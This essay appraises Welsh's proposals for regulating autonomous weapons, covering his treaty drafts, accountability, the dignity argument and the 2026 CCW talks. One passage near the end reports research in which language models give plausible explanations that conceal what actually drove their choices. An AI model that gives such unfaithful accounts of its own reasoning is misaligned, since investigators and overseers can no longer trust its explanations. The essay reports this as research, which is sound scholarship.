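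This is probably a mistake in selecting under the wording of both drafts, because humans defined the class and the machine wrongly confirmed that the excavator belonged to it. This classification works because everyone can check, without relying on the network, that an excavator is not a tank.

Approving a class works less well if the class is "people behaving like insurgents". No list of such people exists, and reasonable observers would disagree about many of them. In practice, the phrase means whatever the network learned from its examples. The vaguer the class, the more its definition comes from the network, even though a human approved it. An army could therefore comply with Draft B on paper by choosing a vague enough phrase.

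Welsh partly anticipated this. He accepts that rules may emerge from machine learning and treats human review as acceptance of the "targeting rules or targeting behaviour". If approving behaviour is enough, an officer could rely on good test results without understanding why the network gives the scores it does. But Welsh also says that humans should be able to comprehend the targeting policy before activation, and admits that this poses "deep challenges" for inscrutable systems. On that stricter reading, Draft B might ban many weapons that use neural networks, and would lose some of its appeal to the countries that want them. The logs don't solve this problem, because they record the picture and the score but not why the network took the excavator for a tank.

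He cites the Go-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero as a reason for optimism, since they learned superhuman tactics but never broke the rules of the game. The comparison is too favorable to weapons. A Go program always has the exact position of every stone, and a simple check can reject an illegal move, but a weapon cannot identify who is in front of it with the same certainty.

The drafts could at least require armies to freeze the network at activation. The officer would then approve a particular version with known test results, and any retraining would need a new approval. A network that kept learning in the field could start to behave differently from the version the officer approved, which is close to what Welsh means by rule-initiating.

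### Who answers for the excavator?

The "accountability gap" that Welsh listed among his worries in 2015 is one reason Human Rights Watch and other campaigners want a ban. He answered it in 2020 by telling Bartneck that the robot is "a puppet on a string", with no feelings, interests or self, so blaming it would be pointless. Whoever wrote the rules is responsible, and if the robot learned from examples, whoever chose the training data and designed the network is responsible for those choices.

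Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* makes this argument more fully. A machine that shoots an armed man in enemy uniform is executing a decision that a human made at "install time", much as a video recorder executes a decision to record a programme. The essayist applies this to trained networks too, and adds that trainers who can't explain their system's decisions are reckless and negligent. This demanding standard would make ignorance itself a fault, so nobody could escape blame by pleading that the network was a black box.

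Bartneck objected that engineers build learning systems to handle situations nobody foresaw, so a programmer could say that the result was unpredictable. Welsh replied mostly by discussing how hard rare events are for self-driving cars, which doesn't settle who is to blame for them.

The law only partly settles who is accountable. The Advisory Council on International Affairs saw a "shift" in accountability to the commander who decides to deploy the weapon. A commander who uses it in a setting it was not built for, or with badly trained operators, may be guilty of recklessness under national criminal law. A conviction at the International Criminal Court is less certain, because most scholars think its statute excludes recklessness. The Quillette essayist would hold commanders liable for robots as they are for human subordinates, but the council rejected this approach. That doctrine punishes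 commanders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and a commander cannot punish a machine.

Now suppose the excavator's driver dies even though everyone was careful. The engineers labelled the pictures competently, the tests found very few errors, and the officer used the weapon in conditions it had been tested for. Welsh's drafts would make the Responsible Officer accountable, but they don't specify whether that means prison, dismissal or writing a report. Convicting someone who did nothing careless would be unjust. The council compared such cases to the failure of an ordinary weapon, which is fair, though it conceded that the risk of failure rises with complexity.

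Welsh's two positions are also in some tension. In 2019 he put responsibility on the officer who activates the weapon, and in 2020 on the people who make the robot. Both can be right, but then several people share responsibility and each can blame the others. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) proposes collective responsibility to deal with this. Compensation, at least, doesn't require finding a guilty person. Welsh suggested an insurance scheme for robots in general, and in war the state could pay.

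### The dignity argument

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then a UN expert on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on weapons that select and engage targets autonomously. He would object to them even if accountability were perfect. As Welsh summarises his argument, handing lethal decisions to machines violates a right to dignity that is even more basic than the right to life. In a fuller form of the argument, the decision to kill a person requires a human being to consider that person's circumstances, and a machine can't do this, however accurate it is, because it doesn't understand what a death means.

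Welsh reports the argument in the 2019 paper without trying to refute it. *In Defence of Combat Robots*, in Quillette, is more combative, and argues that requiring a human to consider each target slows decisions in a fast battle, so a country that insists on it may lose. It adds that humans also make terrible mistakes. The missile that brought down the airliner MH17 was under human control, and the essayist thinks a modern autonomous system could have identified the aircraft as civilian in 50 milliseconds.

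These points show that respecting such a right could lead to more deaths and perhaps a lost war, but not that the right doesn't exist. The install-time argument, which denies that the machine decides anything, is a good answer to the question of who is responsible but a poor one to the question of dignity. If an engineer made the real decision months earlier by typing in a rule about armed men in enemy uniform, then no human ever considered this particular man, which is exactly what Heyns objects to.

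A stronger reply is that ordinary warfare often kills without considering individuals either. The Advisory Council on International Affairs observed that armies have killed at a distance since the ballista, and that the law of armed conflict doesn't require a face-to-face encounter. An artillery crew shelling a trench doesn't consider the circumstances of each soldier in it. If dignity requires individual consideration, the shelling violates dignity too, and few supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons want to condemn artillery. They could answer that the crew at least chose to shell that trench at that moment, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own targets.

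Draft A follows that distinction for new attack drones, but it exempts anti-tank mines, which also kill crews that no human has considered. Its confirmation rule may not help much either, because, as the council pointed out, an operator who presses a button whenever it lights up, with no other information, has no meaningful control. To satisfy Heyns, the officer would need enough time and information to decide against firing.

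## Reception and how the claims stand in 2026

*Ethics and Security Automata* seems to have attracted little attention. The publisher's page for Welsh's book carries two endorsements. Jai Galliott, who wrote the 2015 rebuttal to the open letter, called the book "remarkable for its clarity and its ethical even-handedness". Peter Boltuc, a philosopher at the University of Illinois Springfield, called it a "must read" for anyone who programs, supplies or deploys military and security robots. These endorsements are promotional, and both men had connections to Welsh's work. Galliott was an editor of the book's series, and Boltuc edited the newsletter that printed Welsh's trolley paper in 2016.

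Independent reviews are much harder to find, as is work that builds on the book, the thesis or the treaty drafts, though a specialist journal may have reviewed the book. The clearest sign of Welsh's influence on policy is still the Dutch advisory council's citation of his April 2015 article, but that article appeared more than two years before the book. He probably reached more readers with *An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI* (2021), a free textbook he wrote with Christoph Bartneck, Christoph Lütge and Alan Wagner.

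In the 2019 treaty paper, Welsh thanks several people for discussions, including a New Zealand foreign affairs official, Ron Arkin, Paul Scharre, Galliott and three people from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The acknowledgements aren't evidence that he influenced them, and they can't all have agreed with him, since the campaigners want a ban and Arkin thinks armed robots could save civilians. *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), from Argentina and other states, shares its name with Welsh's proposal, but that isn't evidence of influence either, because the CCW has five protocols and anyone drafting another would call it the sixth.

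With so few reviewers, events since 2019 are a better test of the work.

### Could a narrow ban win consensus?

Welsh wrote that Draft B, which bans only weapons that define their own targets, "may be more likely" to get the consensus the CCW requires.

In 2023 the treaty's members told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to draw up the elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), leaving open whether it would be binding. Even the United States had sponsored draft articles containing prohibitions that year, along with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The articles, cited by the British campaign group Article 36 (2023), rested on existing law. Support for going further then grew. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries declared in September 2025 that the group's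 running draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 backed it a year later.

The draft as it stood in December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), doesn't closely match either of Welsh's versions.

| Question | Draft A | Draft B | Rolling text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the weapon set its own targets? | No | No | States should stop it from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention |
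| Must a person confirm each attack? | Yes, with exemptions | No | No, but "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed |
| Are there limits on duration, area and number of attacks? | No | No | States should restrict the scale of the operation, including all three |
| What records must users keep? | Timestamped logs | Timestamped logs | No logs specified, but states must be able to investigate incidents |

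The rule on mission parameters is closest to Draft B, and it explicitly covers machine learning in the field. But its use of "should" makes it advice, whereas Welsh wrote a prohibition. The prohibitions in the rolling text mostly restate existing law, such as the ban on attacking civilians. The limits on duration and area improve on both of Welsh's drafts.

Welsh's approach to definitions has held up better. He defined autonomous weapons by what they do, and the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* supports that choice by citing the history of the protocol on incendiary weapons. That protocol covers weapons "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and states have argued for years about which munitions fit. The GGE's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, avoided this problem in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript,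 he told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose. He added that a weapon still counts if humans choose the class of target and the machine picks objects within it. A drone with orders to find tanks would therefore count. A drone sent against a particular column that officers had already identified apparently would not, although Welsh's definition might cover it too.

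The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after heavy cuts on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports a Washington Post finding that the United States and Russia had forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. That requirement was the closest equivalent to Draft A's confirmation rule. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), published by China's state news agency, gives more of the Post's account. The two countries also removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that users take ethics into account. Each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes. The Pentagon was revising its own directive on autonomous weapons at the time, and the 2023 version has several provisions similar to those the American diplomats had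 just helped delete.

The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?", fits Turkey's position well. Turkey was ready to join the consensus, but its delegate said for the record that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient foundation for negotiating one.

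The decision fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Løvold (2026) describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a partisan account written for Lex International, a Geneva group that favours a treaty. A majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, this had been weakened to a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status for later.

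Welsh's claim now looks wrong, though it hasn't strictly failed, because states never had to decide on Draft B itself. He assumed that governments resist bans that would deprive them of weapons, so a ban that took nothing from them ought to pass. Russia objects to more than losing weapons. In a United Nations transcript of the September preparations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate saw no convincing argument for any additional restrictions or prohibitions on these weapons, which rules out Draft B as firmly as Draft A.

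Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must pursue them outside the CCW. If they do, they won't need Russia's consent and will have little reason to settle for a ban on weapons that nobody has built. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) repeated the call for a ban on targeting people on 3 December. The ICRC's test is what the weapon attacks, whereas Welsh's is who defined the target. The ICRC's ban would prohibit a weapon that hunts "people behaving like insurgents", even if an officer had carefully approved that description.

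### Do any weapons define their own targets?

In 2019 Welsh wrote that "fully autonomous" weapons were possible in theory but "do not yet exist". He meant machines that decide what kind of thing to attack, as well as selecting and attacking targets without human intervention. Most people use a looser definition that requires only the selecting and attacking, and by that definition he would be wrong today. Countries are already using such weapons, according to the AFP story in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), and Welsh himself had counted some, including the Harpy, in 2019.

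Many of the AI-guided drones in Ukraine do less on their own than the Harpy. A pilot picks a vehicle on the screen, and the software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. In Welsh's terms, the human defines and selects the target, and the machine engages it.

A harder case for Welsh is Lavender, an Israeli targeting system that Yuval Abraham described in *+972 Magazine* in 2024. Intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender learned the features of known militants from data, scored almost everyone in Gaza, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

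If the officers' account is right, the machine largely defined "militant", because in practice the word meant whoever fit the pattern it had learned. Humans still set the threshold and approved the strikes, so Lavender was not fully autonomous. It also wasn't a weapon, and since both of Welsh's drafts regulate weapons systems, a program that produces a list of names might fall outside them. Yet an army that sent such a list straight to drones that could find and attack the people on it would come very close to what Welsh said did not exist, and it would not need to invent any new component.

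His claim therefore probably still holds, at least for publicly documented weapons. It is less reassuring than it was in 2019, because separate systems already perform each of the three functions.

### Explicit rules and the 40-year forecast

Welsh's only complaint in his 2018 review of Scharre's book was that Scharre was "a little dismissive" of AI's ability to make moral decisions. Welsh was largely right about that ability, but most of the progress has come from language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, while he wanted programmers to write the rules out in full. In 2020 he told Bartneck that the whole problem might take 40 or 50 years to solve, but language models made much of the progress needed within five.

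In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues built Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday conduct. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues later tested GPT-4, a general-purpose model, in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). They showed 299 American adults pairs of answers to moral questions, one written by a person and one by GPT-4, without revealing at first that a machine was involved. Participants rated GPT-4's answers higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness.

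This resembles a "reasonable person" test, with ordinary people as the judges. But the participants may partly have been rewarding good prose, and a model can write well without judging consistently. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, reports such inconsistency. The models they tested favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and most of them also leaned towards answering "no" however the researchers worded the question. A weapon with that bias might answer "no" to both "Should I fire?" and "Should I hold fire?" Newer models may no longer have this bias, but Welsh's program could never have had it, because it works from a graph of the case rather than the wording of a question.

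Language models have one large advantage over Welsh's method, because nobody has to describe the whole case in advance. Given a description of a truck near a school, a language model can infer that a child may be in the cab.

A language model is harder to audit than Welsh's 2016 scheme. If a robot guard running that scheme shot a visitor, an investigator could find the line that sets the weight of an innocent life and see, for example, that someone had changed it from 100 to 1. If the guard ran on a language model, she could save the input, freeze the model and reproduce the decision, but she would find billions of numbers and no line that sets the value of a life. She could ask the model for its reasons, but the ones it gave might not be the real ones. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right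 answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and justified their choices with plausible reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern.

Some AI companies have returned to written rules in a different form. Anthropic, for example, trains its models on a published "constitution" of principles. Anyone can read and criticise it, which is part of what Welsh wanted. But the model learns from the document rather than executing it line by line, so a reader can't predict from the text alone what the model will do in a particular case.

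An engineer could combine the two methods by using a language model to turn a messy scene into a list of facts and explicit rules like Welsh's to make the decision. The investigator could then inspect the ethical rules, but she would still have trouble if the language model had listed a yellow excavator as a tank. For weapons, that kind of mistake may be more dangerous than a mistake in the rules.

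Welsh was right that explicit rules are easier to audit, but he has not shown that they work in cases nobody has described for them. Machines became able to judge written cases far sooner than he forecast. His forecast is harder to dismiss for a robot that must work out for itself what is happening in front of it before it uses force.

### Do robots that use force reduce the total risk?

Welsh hoped in 2015 that autonomous weapons might reduce casualties, and Russia now makes a similar case in Geneva. Its delegate told the September 2026 meeting that these weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harm. He offered no figures, and his government was resisting any new limits on them.

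Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that AI guidance in the final stretch of flight had raised the share of drones hitting their targets in the war in Ukraine from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The effect on total risk depends on how the army uses that accuracy. At a hit rate of 15 percent, an army needs 100 drones to destroy 15 targets. At 75 percent, it needs only 20, and far fewer would go astray and hit homes. But an army in a long war will probably still launch all 100 and destroy 75 targets.

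The hit rate also measures only whether a drone reached the target its pilot had chosen, not whether the pilot chose lawfully. UN human rights monitors found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon. Human pilots flew most of these drones while watching live video, which should have helped them recognise civilians. Defenders of autonomy can fairly point out that having a human in the loop did not protect those people. Critics can answer that cheap drones have spread much as the signatories of the 2015 letter feared, and that removing the need for a skilled pilot would put more drones in the air.

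The critics don't have a measured total either. Løvold quotes Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, who argues that AI is already used in battlefield targeting and that every delay to a treaty puts civilians at risk. Her fear is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a machine kills more civilians than a frightened soldier would in the same place.

A fair comparison would need records of similar attacks with and without autonomy, including how many attacks each side made and who died in them. No such public dataset seems to exist, so the question is about as open as it was when Welsh asked for "hard data" in 2015. The logs his treaty drafts require would supply some of this data, but armies would hold them and have little reason to publish the ones that show civilian deaths.
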